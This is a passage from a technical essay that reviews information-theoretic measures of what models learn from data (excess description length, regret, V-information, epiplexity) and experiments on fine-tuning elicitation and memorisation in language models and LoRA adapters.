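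Blier and Ollivier give a more general result for random labels by counting the number of short messages. For any code, the chance of saving more than 11 bits on the whole list is at most about one in a thousand. This result does not limit how many bits a model can waste. Stopping training before the held-out loss rises prevents most of the waste, and Donoway and colleagues recommend doing so when estimating the most that a model can extract from a dataset.

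### How much one label can tell

Donoway and colleagues use another toy problem to try to explain how a single example can teach a model so much. A learner considers *m* equally likely rules and sees a label that only one of them predicts, so its uncertainty about the rule falls from log₂ *m* bits to zero. In section 6.2 of their paper, they wrongly conclude that the mutual information between the label and the rule can be as large as log₂ *m* even when the label has little entropy. Mutual information can't exceed the label's entropy, because knowing the rule can't remove more entropy than the label has. A yes-or-no label therefore gives at most 1 bit about the rule on average.

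One surprising label can carry many bits. Suppose that 1,024 rules are equally likely, and that exactly one of them gives "yes" for a certain input. If the label is "yes", it takes 10 bits to send and removes all 10 bits of uncertainty, but this happens only once in 1,024 times. Otherwise the label is "no", which takes about 0.0014 bits and leaves 1,023 rules possible. The average is about 0.011 bits. An input for which half the remaining rules give "yes" would be much better, since its label always provides 1 bit, and ten such labels could identify the rule.

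The formal version, Proposition 5.2, has a related problem. According to the proposition, one label can add log₂ *k* bits to EDL while generalisation improves by log₂ *m* bits, where *k* is the number of possible labels and *m* is the number of rules. This requires that exactly one rule predicts the label that occurred, and that the same number of rules, *m*/*k*, predicts each possible label. Together these conditions force *m*/*k* to equal 1, so *m* = *k* and the two quantities are equal. With 1,024 rules and yes-or-no labels, for example, the second condition requires 512 rules for each label, but the first allows only one for the label that occurred.

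The idea is still partly right. Suppose a model gives equal probability to two rules that disagree about every input. The first label takes 1 bit to encode and identifies the correct rule, so every later label takes 0 bits. The EDL is 1 bit, however long the list. But a copy of the model that never trained would need 1 bit for each new label, or 1,000 bits for a thousand of them. One bit of training can therefore save many bits if the model can already apply both rules and only has to find out which one to use. This is probably the best way to understand the report in *Bits That Count* that a few bits can unlock much of a language model's performance.

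Another advantage of language models is that their labels are often whole pieces of text. Donoway and colleagues point out that the answer to "What is 2 + 2?" could be "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". One example answer can show which kind of reply the task calls for, and it can convey more than 1 bit of information.

### Rare rules, many facts and answer formats

The remaining toy problems concern how EDL changes with dataset size. In the simplest one, a rule counts in proportion to how often it applies. A rule that saves 3 bits on 1% of inputs reduces the average loss by only 0.03 bits per label, even if those inputs are the ones people care about most.

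In the next, a task consists of *K* separate facts. The learner needs one example of each, and knowing a fact saves Δ bits whenever it comes up. After *n* random examples, the expected EDL is approximately

EDL = *K*Δ × [1 − (1 + *u*)e⁻ᵘ], where *u* = *n*/*K*

EDL grows slowly at first, because a learner that knows only a few facts can rarely use them on new data. It levels off at *K*Δ once the learner knows nearly everything. EDL per example rises, peaks and then falls. Donoway and colleagues associate the peak with nearly complete coverage of the facts, but by their formula it comes at about 1.79 examples per fact, when the learner has seen around 83% of the facts. With 1,000 facts, the peak comes at 1,790 examples, while seeing every fact takes about 7,500 on average.

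The weekday models from earlier illustrate this problem. A learner that fills in a lookup table has to learn 365 facts of about 2.66 bits each, so its EDL approaches 970 bits. A learner that already divides by 7 only has to learn the weekday for each of the seven remainders, so its EDL approaches 19 bits. Both finish with the same loss on days within the year. The lookup table's EDL is about fifty times larger, even though the table can't be used to find the weekday of day 400.

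The last toy problem separates the format of an answer, such as beginning with "The answer is", from the ability to get it right. Suppose the format accounts for 2 bits of loss, which fall steadily to zero over 10 examples, and the ability accounts for 3 bits, which fall steadily to zero over 1,000. EDL per example reaches about 1 bit at 10 examples. It then drops to about 0.25 at around 80 examples, because the format has already been learned and the ability has hardly begun to develop. By 1,000 examples it has risen to 1.5. Someone who looked only at small datasets would see EDL per example falling and might conclude that the model could already do the task. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend counting only the bits of the answer itself.

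### "EDL Is Not Semantic Information"

In section 6.3 of their paper, Donoway and colleagues write that better predictions may come from understanding, pattern matching, memorisation or the use of statistical regularities, and that EDL is the same in each case. They also say that EDL doesn't measure knowledge "in any philosophical sense".

Code length alone doesn't show whether a model learned a rule or a table. In the weekday example, the rule learner needed 19 bits and the table learner 970. But a rule learner with a very low learning rate could also accumulate 970 bits before it settled, and a table learner that began with most rows filled in could need only 19. To infer the mechanism, one would have to know the starting point and the algorithm, and rule out other mechanisms that give the same losses.

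A score of zero is especially hard to interpret, because a model gets it either by already doing the task perfectly or by learning nothing and still guessing. The held-out loss distinguishes these two cases, but it doesn't distinguish a model that understands the task from one that has stored the answers.

### Regret from the training data alone

EDL needs held-out data. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses regret, which is the code length of the training labels on the first pass minus their code length under the final model. Regret counts everything the model has come to fit, whether or not it is useful for new data, so it can differ greatly from EDL. The overconfident memoriser's random labels took 3,322 bits to encode on the first pass and take almost none under the final model, so its regret is about 3,322 bits, while its EDL is −1,678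 bits.

Yang and colleagues prove that regret limits how much information the final parameters contain. Suppose we keep the training inputs, repeatedly draw new labels for them from the same source, and train a fresh model each time. If *T*(parameters) is the probability that such a run ends with the same parameters as the original training, then the description length of those parameters is −log₂ *T*(parameters). When training involves no randomness of its own, expected regret is at least as large as the average description length.

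The argument takes three steps, all with the inputs held fixed:

1. Regret is log₂(*Q*/*S*), where *Q* is the final model's probability for the whole list of training labels and *S* is the prequential code's probability for it.
2. The theorem assumes that *Q* is at least *T*(labels given parameters), the probability that these were the training labels, judging from the final parameters. By Bayes' rule this equals *P*(labels)/*T*(parameters), where *P* is the true probability of the labels.
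3. Regret is therefore at least −log₂ *T*(parameters) + log₂(*P*(labels)/*S*). The average of the last term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative.

The assumption in the second step can fail if the model fits its training labels badly, or if it memorises them so thoroughly that they can be recovered exactly from its parameters. Nobody can check the assumption directly for a real network. This may not matter much for a model that fits its training labels almost perfectly, because its regret is nearly as large as the whole prequential code length, which is a valid limit without the assumption. That limit holds because the parameters can't contain more information about the labels than the labels themselves do.

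This description length measures how much the final parameters depend on the labels, not the size of a file. Computing it would require retraining the network on an enormous number of alternative labellings.

Yang and colleagues also derive a guarantee about test errors, but it is empty because it allows every test answer to be wrong, however small the regret. The guarantee applies to a pool of examples divided at random into a training set and a test set, and it excludes results whose probability under a random division is below some threshold. The longer the description of the model, the lower the threshold. Their description includes which examples went into the training set, and this alone lowers the threshold below one over the number of possible divisions. If a model gets every training example right and every test example wrong, the chance that a random division would separate them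 this way is exactly one over that number, so the guarantee doesn't exclude it. The same is true if the model makes some errors in training.

The evidence that regret is related to generalisation therefore comes from experiments. Yang and colleagues trained 540 networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 and 99 on CIFAR-100, varying network size and several training settings. They compared regret with the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's performance on training data and on test data. The correlations were above 0.9 on both datasets, and on CIFAR-10 the correlation was 0.92 for the gap in both loss and errors. An existing estimate of the information in the parameters had correlations of only 0.25 for loss and 0.08 for errors.

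The CIFAR-10 figures cover only networks with training accuracy above 85%. On CIFAR-100, three networks that had barely learned their training data had negative regret, which can't be a limit on any description length.

These correlations are less surprising than they look. Subtracting the definition of EDL from that of regret gives

regret/*n* = EDL/*n* + (held-out loss − training loss)

The part in brackets is the generalisation gap in loss. Regret per label is the gap plus EDL per label, so regret and the gap will move together unless EDL varies a lot between networks or tends to fall as the gap grows. Yang and colleagues never use the test set to compute regret, so the result isn't circular. But the network codes each block of training labels before it trains on them, so the prequential code length is itself a series of held-out tests, and it makes sense that performance on these would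 predict performance on one more. Researchers can usefully estimate the gap this way without setting any data aside. The correlations are fairly weak evidence that *compressing the parameters* is what makes networks generalise.

### Short parameters and compressed internal states

So far compression has meant a short code for the labels or the parameters. In the information bottleneck tradition, a network is compressive if its internal states keep little information about the particular input, ideally only what the task needs. Yang and colleagues try to connect these two senses of compression.

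Their starting point is that a network learns how to turn inputs into internal states from the same inputs that researchers then use to measure compression. If *X* is the set of training inputs, *Z* the internal states they produce and φ the learned mapping from one to the other, then

I(*X*; *Z*) ≤ I(*X*; *Z* given φ) + I(*X*; φ)

The first term on the right is the information the states keep about the inputs once the mapping is fixed. The second is a correction for how much the mapping depends on the training inputs. The parameters determine the mapping, so the correction can't be larger than the average length of a code for the parameters.

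A short code for a network's parameters limits only the correction, so it doesn't establish Yang and colleagues' conclusion that the network is also compressive in the information-bottleneck sense. The theorem about regret doesn't establish it either, because it holds the inputs fixed and concerns the labels, whereas the correction measures dependence on the inputs.

The weekday models show that either kind of compression can occur without the other. An internal state that copies the day number needs no learned parameters, but it keeps all 8.5 bits about which of the 365 days the input was. The lookup table needs about 1,025 bits to store the weekdays, but the entry it retrieves keeps only 2.8 bits about the input, enough to identify the weekday but not the date.

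## Information that depends on the observer's computing power

EDL and regret measure what one learner gains from one set of labels. A simpler measure leaves out the learner and includes everything a predictor with unlimited computing power could learn from the data. This amount is exactly defined, but a real predictor may be able to use almost none of that information.

### The best possible predictor

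In *Predictability, complexity and learning* (2001), William Bialek, Ilya Nemenman and Naftali Tishby define the predictive information in a stream of data as the mutual information between its past and its future. If S(*T*) is the entropy of a stretch of length *T*, then a past of length *T* and a future of length *T*′ share

I(past; future) = S(*T*) + S(*T*′) − S(*T* + *T*′)

(This is not the operational sense of predictive information, so "past–future information" is a safer name for it.)

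If a stream lists the weekdays in order from a random starting day, the first day determines all the others. A stretch of any length therefore has an entropy of 2.81 bits, and the formula gives 2.81 + 2.81 − 2.81 = 2.81 bits. For a fair coin, every toss adds 1 bit of entropy, so the terms cancel and past tosses provide no information about future ones.

If the coin has an unknown bias, past tosses help predict future ones. The information they give about an endless future grows by about half a bit each time the number of tosses doubles. With several unknown parameters, each doubling adds about half a bit per parameter. The growth can be much faster when the data have no finite list of parameters to learn. Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby simulated three chains of a billion magnetic spins, each pointing up or down. When the force between neighbours stayed fixed, the information that past spins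 gave about future ones stayed constant as the length increased. It grew logarithmically with length when they reset the force every 400,000 spins, and as a power of the length when they also added forces between distant spins. Total entropy grew in proportion to length in all three chains, so it didn't distinguish them.

Past–future information has been called a property of the data because its definition doesn't refer to any class of models. But its entropies come from the true probabilities, however much computation those take to calculate. For example, a pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. Suppose the seed has 128 bits. Once the past is long enough to identify the seed, it determines the whole future, and the past–future information is 128 bits. However, finding the seed might require trying 2¹²⁸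 possibilities. A predictor that can't do this needs 1 bit to encode each new bit, as it would for coin tosses.

### V-information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, put the predictor's limits into the definition. They first choose a family V of allowed predictors. The V-entropy of *Y*, H_V(*Y*), is the lowest average code length that any member of V achieves without seeing *X*, and H_V(*Y* given *X*) is the lowest that any member achieves after seeing it. The V-information from *X* to *Y* is the difference:

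I_V(*X* → *Y*) = H_V(*Y*) − H_V(*Y* given *X*)

If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. Every family must let its predictors ignore *X*, so V-information is never negative.

The number of a day in the year has 2.81 bits of mutual information with the weekday. Let V contain only predictors that divide the numbers from 1 to 365 into at most seven consecutive stretches and assign one set of weekday probabilities to each. Long stretches contain all the weekdays about equally often, so the V-information is close to zero. Replacing each day number with its remainder after division by 7 raises the V-information to the full 2.81 bits, because each remainder can then have its own stretch.

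Xu and colleagues illustrate this with encrypted messages. In RSA, anyone can encrypt a message with a public key, but decrypting it without the private key is infeasible. Suppose an army sends letters, half of which order an attack, and V contains programs that can read English but can't decrypt.

| What the programs receive | Mutual information with the plan | V-information about the plan |
|---|---|---|
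| Encrypted letter | 1 bit | About 0 bits |
| Decrypted letter | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The encrypted letter has the same mutual information with the plan as the plain letter, because enough computation can recover the plain letter from it. A reader has to decrypt the letter to use that information.

The data processing inequality is a theorem that no calculation on *X* can increase its mutual information with *Y*. Decrypting the letter leaves the mutual information at 1 bit, so the theorem still holds, although Xu and colleagues describe V-information as violating it. Decryption raises V-information because the programs in V can't decrypt the letter. If V also contained every program that decrypts a letter and then reads it, decrypting the letter beforehand would not raise V-information.

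Unlike mutual information, V-information can differ depending on which variable is used to predict the other. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from their product is very hard. For a family of fast programs, the primes can therefore have much more V-information about the product than the product has about the primes.

Another advantage is that V-information is easier to estimate from samples. Xu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the estimation error, which halves with four times as many samples for typical families of predictors. The choice of family still matters, because a very rich one can overfit and a very simple one can miss the relationship.

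Letting V be the family of *all* fast programs causes a problem, because it would include a program that has the private key written into it and can decrypt the letters quickly. The encrypted letters would then have 1 bit of V-information, although nobody without the key could find that program. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* makes the general objection that V-information limits the time a predictor takes to run, but not the time it takes to find one.

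### Separating structure from randomness

V-entropy measures how unpredictable the data remain, not how much a predictor has to contain to predict them that well. Marc Finzi and the other researchers behind *From Entropy to Epiplexity* wanted to measure both. They consider every program that can calculate the probability of a dataset, and generate samples like it, within a time limit *T*. Among these, they choose the program *P* with the smallest value of

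length of *P* + expected code length of the data under *P*

The first part, for the chosen program, is the data's epiplexity, and the second is their time-bounded entropy. Suppose only three programs can model a dataset of 10,000 bits:

| Program | Running time | Program length | Code length of the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats every bit as a coin toss | 1 second | 100 bits | 10,000 bits | 10,100 bits |
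| Recognises many common patterns | 1 minute | 2,000 bits | 5,000 bits | 7,000 bits |
| Applies the exact rule | 1 hour | 300 bits | 0 bits | 300 bits |

The epiplexity is 100 bits with a limit of one second, 2,000 bits with a limit of one minute, and 300 bits with a limit of one hour. Loosening the limit can't raise the total, because all the earlier programs remain available, but it can raise or lower the epiplexity. Chess is a real example of this trade-off. A short program could play perfectly by examining every continuation, given an enormous amount of time. The network in the game-playing system AlphaZero, which has to choose its moves quickly, has tens of millions of parameters.

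Finzi and colleagues prove that, for observers limited to polynomial time, the output of a pseudorandom generator has almost the maximum time-bounded entropy, about 1 bit per bit of output, and almost no epiplexity. Polynomial time means that an observer's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the data. The output's Shannon entropy is at most the length of the seed.

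The proof works by contradiction. If a fast program could encode the output in noticeably fewer bits than a random string needs, someone could use it to distinguish the output from random strings, which the definition of a pseudorandom generator rules out. Encoding the output therefore takes nearly as many bits as the output contains. A program that treats every bit as a coin toss keeps the total code length, including the program itself, within a small constant of the output's length, so the best program must be very short. The theorem assumes that pseudorandom generators exist, as cryptographers conjecture.

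Finzi and colleagues argue that their time limit covers training as well as prediction, which would avoid their objection to V-information. The limit does cover training in their estimates, but the formal definition limits only the running time of the finished program. Their proof that epiplexity can grow without bound uses a program containing a secret key that no fast learner could work out from the data. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) describes epiplexity as a static quantity, the structure that is there in principle however learning proceeds, which seems the better reading of the definition.

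### Two ways to estimate it

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks of many sizes for different lengths of time and look for the smallest total within each computing limit. The program is a recipe for repeating the training run, so training time counts towards the limit.

Their simpler, prequential estimate of the program's length is regret, the first-pass code length minus the code length under the final model. Finzi and colleagues give two reasons why the estimate isn't rigorous:

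1. **Both code lengths may be too long.** Suppose the shortest program for the data and the model together has 900 bits, and the shortest for the data given the model has 600. The model then accounts for about 300 bits. If the practical codes take 1,000 and 950 bits, the estimate is only 50.
2. **The subtraction ignores running time.** The theorem that justifies it assumes unlimited computation. Even with perfect codes, it would show only that a program of about the right length exists, not that it runs within the limit.

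The requential estimate avoids both problems by using the student and teacher scheme of Qiu and colleagues, which gives an actual code for the student with a known running time. The code's length is roughly the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's predictions and the student's, summed over all training steps. The requential estimate takes 2 to 10 times as long to compute as the prequential estimate, which is usually several times larger. The two estimates rank datasets in mostly the same order, though Finzi and colleagues warn that this isn't guaranteed. Qiu and colleagues point out that their code is still flawed because it only grows, so it counts information that the student learned early and later forgot.

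Qiu and colleagues used requential coding to compare kinds of data and found little learnable structure in random strings or simple repeating ones, much more in images, and the most in text. Finzi and colleagues used the same method and found that small photographs contained more total information than text or chess games but had the lowest epiplexity. Over 99% of the information in the photographs was random, such as the exact shades of individual pixels. A formula that Finzi and colleagues derived from prequential coding puts the epiplexity of a trillion tokens of text at about 90 billion bits (11 gigabytes), or roughly 3% of the text's total information, assuming unlimited computing power.

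### Three rules for a row of cells

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all change at once. A cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule gives the next value for each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Finzi and colleagues trained networks to look at a row of 64 cells and predict the row 48 steps later. They compared three rules:

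- **Rule 15:** a cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value.
- **Rule 30:** a cell copies its left neighbour, but reverses the copied value if the cell itself or its right neighbour is 1.
- **Rule 54:** a cell keeps its own value, but reverses it if either neighbour is 1.

The first row determines the later one, so a predictor with unlimited computing power could predict the later one with certainty under any of the rules. The networks got very different results.

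| Rule | Loss during training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Falls quickly, then levels off | Low | Low |
| 30 | Doesn't fall | Maximal | Almost none |
| 54 | Keeps falling slowly | Medium | High |

Rule 15 is easy because the 48 reversals cancel out, and each cell ends up with the value that began 48 places to its left. Rules 30 and 54 are about equally simple to write down, but the networks could learn something only from rule 54. It produces "gliders", small patterns that travel along the row and collide in regular ways. A network that recognises them can predict part of the result without following every cell.

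An ordinary program can compute rule 30's output exactly with only 64 × 48 = 3,072 cell updates, far less work than the networks do for each row, although Finzi and colleagues say the output is intractable to predict with limited computation. Such a program would be short and run well within the time limit, so by the formal definition all three rules should have low epiplexity and almost no time-bounded entropy at this budget. The measured values describe what networks of this kind can learn by training, not what any program could do with the same computing power. Finzi and colleagues list the restriction to one type of network as a source of error and expect it to be minor in most cases, but here it changes the result completely.

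The number of steps matters too. In a separate test with only 8 steps of rule 30, a network learned to predict forwards as well as theoretically possible, but it fell short of that when working backwards from the later row to the earlier one.

### More structure than the source

A predictor sometimes has to contain more than the program that produced the data. In an example Finzi and colleagues borrow from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, the author of a murder mystery can pick the murderer first and then plant the clues, but a reader who wants to predict the murderer's name has to reason from the clues.

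The researchers tested the idea with sequences made from eight distinct symbols. Each example began with a table of the probabilities that one symbol would follow another, and continued with 512 symbols drawn using that table. They then hid the table's entries for some of the symbols. To predict well, a network had to read the probabilities it could see and estimate the others from the sequence so far, although the program that generated the sequences did no estimation. The network's final loss matched the loss a predictor using both methods would achieve. Epiplexity was higher with part of the table hidden than with all or none of it hidden, cases in which one method is enough.

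### When the exact rule comes within reach

A further experiment with rule 54 showed the same rise and fall as the three-program example. Finzi and colleagues had networks predict 64 steps ahead. Some networks predicted the final row directly. Others, which the researchers call looped, wrote out every fourth row along the way, so each prediction covered only 4 steps.

With small budgets, the direct networks had the smallest total, and epiplexity rose with computing power, probably because these networks were learning about more kinds of glider and collision. Past a certain budget, the looped networks did better, and both the total and the epiplexity dropped abruptly. Finzi and colleagues think the looped networks had probably learned the short update rule and were applying it repeatedly. If so, they represented the process better than the direct networks did, with fewer bits of structure.

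The paper does not examine the networks' internals to check this. The drop came from a different type of network becoming the best choice, not from any single network replacing its patterns with a rule. The looped networks also had help from training targets that included the intermediate rows, which the direct networks were not given. Even so, writing out only 2, 4 or 8 rows gave no advantage.

Finzi and colleagues consider this case unusual and expect observers with more computing power to find more structure in most natural data. But Qiu and colleagues found that, on natural data too, larger networks reached the same loss with shorter codes, even as the number of parameters grew about a hundredfold.

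Low epiplexity is therefore as hard to interpret as low EDL. It could mean that the networks learned nothing, as with rule 30, that the process was simple, as with rule 15, or that the networks learned the short rule that produces complicated behaviour. Time-bounded entropy identifies the first case, because the data still look random to the networks, but it doesn't distinguish between the other two.

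### Is structural information about anything?

Finzi and colleagues write that epiplexity measures the amount of structural information "irrespective of its content", so it doesn't measure meaning, although "structural information" sounds closer to meaning than a count of bits does. The calendar and the painted pegs have the same epiplexity once their labels are coded 0 to 6, because the same program models both. Epiplexity doesn't measure correctness either, because a calendar that gives every weekday one day late needs a program of about the same length as a correct one.

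*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) defines epiplexity a second way, as the mutual information between an agent's internal state and the hidden structure of its environment. This comes closer to information *about* something, but only because a researcher has specified the hidden structure. High mutual information also doesn't show that the agent uses the information or could be wrong about the environment. Where the hidden structure isn't accessible, the paper returns to the definition based on program length.

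Epiplexity does not measure usefulness either. Finzi and colleagues suggest that data with more structure should help models with a wider range of new tasks, but they warn that the structure may be irrelevant to any particular task. Li (2026), in *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*, built two artificial datasets to show how this could happen. In the first, the sequences had a very regular background, but only 10% contained the cue that determined the answer. In the second, the background was less regular and 95% contained the cue. Li trained a network on each dataset and tested how well a small predictor could read the answer from the network's internal states when the background changed. In all three runs, the first dataset scored higher on a measure meant to reflect total structure. The predictor was more accurate with the second dataset in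 two runs, by 25 and 47 percentage points, and the third run was nearly a tie.

Li's score was essentially the network's lowest held-out loss, which is closer to time-bounded entropy than to epiplexity. A network that learns an easy pattern immediately has both a low loss and a low epiplexity. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against epiplexity itself. The argument behind it still applies, however, because a model can use most of its bits on a background that doesn't matter for the task.

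*Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) calls the link between epiplexity and performance on unfamiliar data largely untested. Its method extrapolates loss curves to choose the training data expected to add the most epiplexity, and the paper reports that higher epiplexity went with better performance in several settings. This result is compatible with Li's argument. Epiplexity may be a useful guide to training data when the model's future tasks are unknown, but when the task is known, it makes more sense to measure what helps with that task.

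## Training experiments: new, latent and memorised information

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a small dataset for one task. If a language model fails at multiplication before fine-tuning and succeeds afterwards, the training may have taught it to multiply, or it may only have brought out an ability the model already had. Researchers call the first case teaching and the second elicitation. Test scores can't distinguish them because, as Donoway and colleagues point out, a model with a hidden ability and a model without it can start with the same score, and both can improve with more data. The number of bits the training had to supply might distinguish them better.

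### The price of an ability in bits

*Bits That Count* measures that number with EDL, the bits needed to encode the training labels on the first pass minus the bits needed to encode an equal number of new labels with the final model. Its tasks include arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. It reports that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance.

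Donoway and colleagues preview experiments with the same measure on Llama 3 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B, which has presumably seen little arithmetic. As the dataset grew, EDL per token fell steadily in elicitation but rose at first in teaching, because early examples made later ones more useful.

In a control experiment, the researchers shuffled the labels at random, and EDL fell to nearly zero, so it doesn't merely reflect how much training took place. Most of the EDL probably didn't come from learning the labels' format or frequencies either, since shuffling preserves both. Harm from memorising could have cancelled out a gain from learning the format, but stopping the training early makes this less likely. The control doesn't show whether an ability was latent, since both elicitation and teaching use real labels.

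In the most informative experiment, the researchers first taught the model a skill, such as multiplication written with operator signs, and then measured how much information it needed for the target task. The earlier training reduced this amount by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, so training on the target task now looked like elicitation rather than teaching.

Donoway and colleagues also found a difference between elicitation and teaching when they trained only a few parameters. A common way to do this is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model's weight matrices and adds a small trainable correction to each. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, the correction is the product of a 1,000 × *r* matrix and an *r* × 1,000 matrix, where *r* is the rank. At rank 8, LoRA trains 16,000 parameters instead of a million. The corrections together form an adapter. They report that adapters do markedly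 worse than full fine-tuning once EDL per trained parameter passes a threshold of about 0.01 to 0.1 bits in elicitation and more than 1 bit in teaching. They leave open why the thresholds have these values.

Some tasks need far fewer trained parameters than an adapter has. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) trained only randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 of them recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands. Across task formats, model sizes and model families, the relationship between the number of trained parameters and the share of the gap recovered fitted a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off.

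A hundred parameters of 32 bits each can hold at most 3,200 bits, and their random positions carry no information about the task. The pretrained model must therefore have supplied nearly everything else that the improved performance required. Still, 3,200 bits is more than enough to store a full table of weekdays for a year, which takes only about 1,025. The number of parameters needed also depends on the task, as well as on what the model had learned. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) found that an image network needed more trainable dimensions for a task with 100 classes than for one with ten, although its total number of parameters was nearly the same.

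### Did the model already know?

When a model needs only a little training to show an ability, it may already have had the ability, or it may have learned something new but simple, using features it already had.

Suppose a model already divides day numbers by 7 to find the weekday, and a town draws lots to decide on which weekdays it will collect rubbish. The model's training data can't have included the schedule, which didn't exist yet. But the schedule consists of only seven yes-or-no answers, one for each weekday, so about 7 bits are enough for the model to give the right answer for every date.

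The scaling pattern doesn't reveal the difference either. The formula for a task made of separate facts puts the peak in EDL per example at about 1.79 examples per fact, or about 13 examples for seven facts. If the smallest dataset in an experiment had 20 examples, the researchers would see only the fall after the peak and would classify the rubbish schedule as elicited. A steady fall seems to show that there was little left to learn, but all of it could be new.

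The pre-teaching experiment rules out one simple explanation, that some tasks are easy to learn because their labels are easy for any learner. The same task became much easier to learn after the model had learned a related skill, so prior learning caused the improvement. This supports the inference that a task will be easy to learn if the model already has the skill. People want to make the reverse inference, from easy learning to the model already having the skill, but that would require knowing that nothing else makes a task easy to learn.

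The weekday models show why this is a real gap. A learner that already divides by 7 can learn the calendar with about a fiftieth of the bits needed to fill in a table. Teaching a learner to divide by 7 would therefore reduce the bits it needs by a factor well within the reported range, even if the lessons never mentioned weekdays. After those lessons, it would be more natural to say that the learner had a useful part of the calendar than that it had the calendar latently. An experiment could test this by teaching some models the skill and others only its ingredients, such as reading the same notation and handling the same digits. If both groups then needed equally few bits to learn the target task, needing few bits would not be evidence of the skill.

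*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) compared models whose earlier training had given them abilities more or less relevant to a new task, such as counting. Fine-tuning took longer when the model lacked a strongly relevant ability. With a small learning rate, it succeeded if the model had a strongly relevant ability and failed if it had only a weakly relevant one. Quick learning is therefore a sign that the model already had abilities close to those the task needs, and tightly limiting the training makes this test more selective. How close those abilities must be before the model counts as already able to do the task is partly a matter of definition.

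Cases where fine-tuning on a single example is enough are better evidence for latent ability. One short answer can't specify how to solve thousands of different problems, so the rest has to come from the starting parameters or the training algorithm. Gradient descent contains no arithmetic, which leaves the starting parameters. They may have held the whole method, or only parts that the example connected. To tell which, researchers have to find the ability in the model before fine-tuning, for instance by trying other prompts or by finding the computation inside it.

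*Bits That Count* says that a model with a latent dangerous ability poses a very different risk from one that lacks the ability. I would instead judge the risk by the number of bits needed to obtain the ability, because an ability that takes 7 bits to add is about as easy to obtain as one that takes 7 bits to bring out.

For assessing risk, the amount of fine-tuning a model needs to show a capability matters more than whether the fine-tuning taught the capability or brought out a latent one. That distinction does matter for working out what the model had learned before fine-tuning, and the amount of fine-tuning needed isn't enough to tell which happened.

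### Bits that help with nothing new

Training can also store bits that are useless on new data. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how many such bits a model can hold by training it on random sequences, which have nothing to learn except the sequences themselves. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn uniformly from 2,048 possibilities, so a token carries 11 bits and a sequence carries 704. If a trained model can encode a sequence in 104 bits, it has memorised 600 bits of it.

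The total memorised information rose with the size of the dataset and then levelled off. Morris and colleagues took the highest total as the model's capacity, and found about 3.6 bits per parameter in GPT-2-style models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision went unused. These figures are lower bounds, because gradient descent may not find the best way to store the data.

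On real text, a model can save bits by storing a passage or by learning the language. Morris and colleagues separate the two by comparing the model with a reference model trained on much more text. They define "unintended memorisation" as only the bits that the model saves beyond those the reference model saves. For example, if both models can work out 2¹⁰⁰, a correct answer in the training data doesn't count as memorised.

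This definition depends only on what the models predict. Suppose the trained model looks up weekdays in a table, the reference model calculates them from remainders, and both give the right day a probability of 0.9. The trained model saves no bits compared with the reference, so its unintended memorisation is zero, even though it has stored every answer.

As the text dataset grew, unintended memorisation rose until the model was full and then fell. Part of the fall comes from the comparison with a large reference model, which predicts better than a small model trained on a lot of text. But the small model's loss on new text also changed, rising as the dataset approached the model's capacity and falling rapidly once the dataset exceeded it. Morris and colleagues suggest that once a model can no longer store examples separately, it has to share information between them, which makes it generalise.

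They also tested whether models could continue passages from their training data word for word. Models trained on enough text did this no more often for training passages than for unseen ones. Reproducing a training passage is therefore weak evidence that a model has memorised it.

### What an adapter can hold

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, applied the random-sequence method to adapters. On a model with 2.2 million parameters, the adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning. With about the same number of parameters, adapters on the layers that process each position separately stored 1.5 times as much as adapters on the attention layers, which move information between positions.

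Pretraining a model apparently doesn't increase how much arbitrary data an adapter can store. An adapter on a frozen network with random parameters at first stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, against 2.80 on a network trained on Wikipedia text. But the random network's outputs were too small to give any token a probability above about 2%. When Tan and colleagues let training adjust one number that scaled all the outputs, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter on the random network and 2.96 on the pretrained one. If pretraining makes a task easier to learn, it does so by reducing how much the adapter has to store.

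The same study shows that accuracy on new data can be a poor measure of memorisation. It trained some adapters on three-digit addition with ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the right answers, and others with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model tries several answers and training favours those that earn a reward. Both methods raised accuracy on new sums from 77% to about 94–96%. With adapters trained on other sums as the baseline, the supervised adapters had stored about 193 bits specific to their 2,000 training examples, and the GRPO adapters about 57.

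Supervised fine-tuning and GRPO differed more sharply when Tan and colleagues planted random codes in the training data that the model could produce only from memory. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the bits of two-digit codes and 60% of the bits of eight-digit ones. GRPO stored none, because the model rarely or never guessed the codes, so there were almost no correct guesses to reward. Both methods still reached 100% on new questions from the ordinary part of the task.

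### Why the figures don't convert

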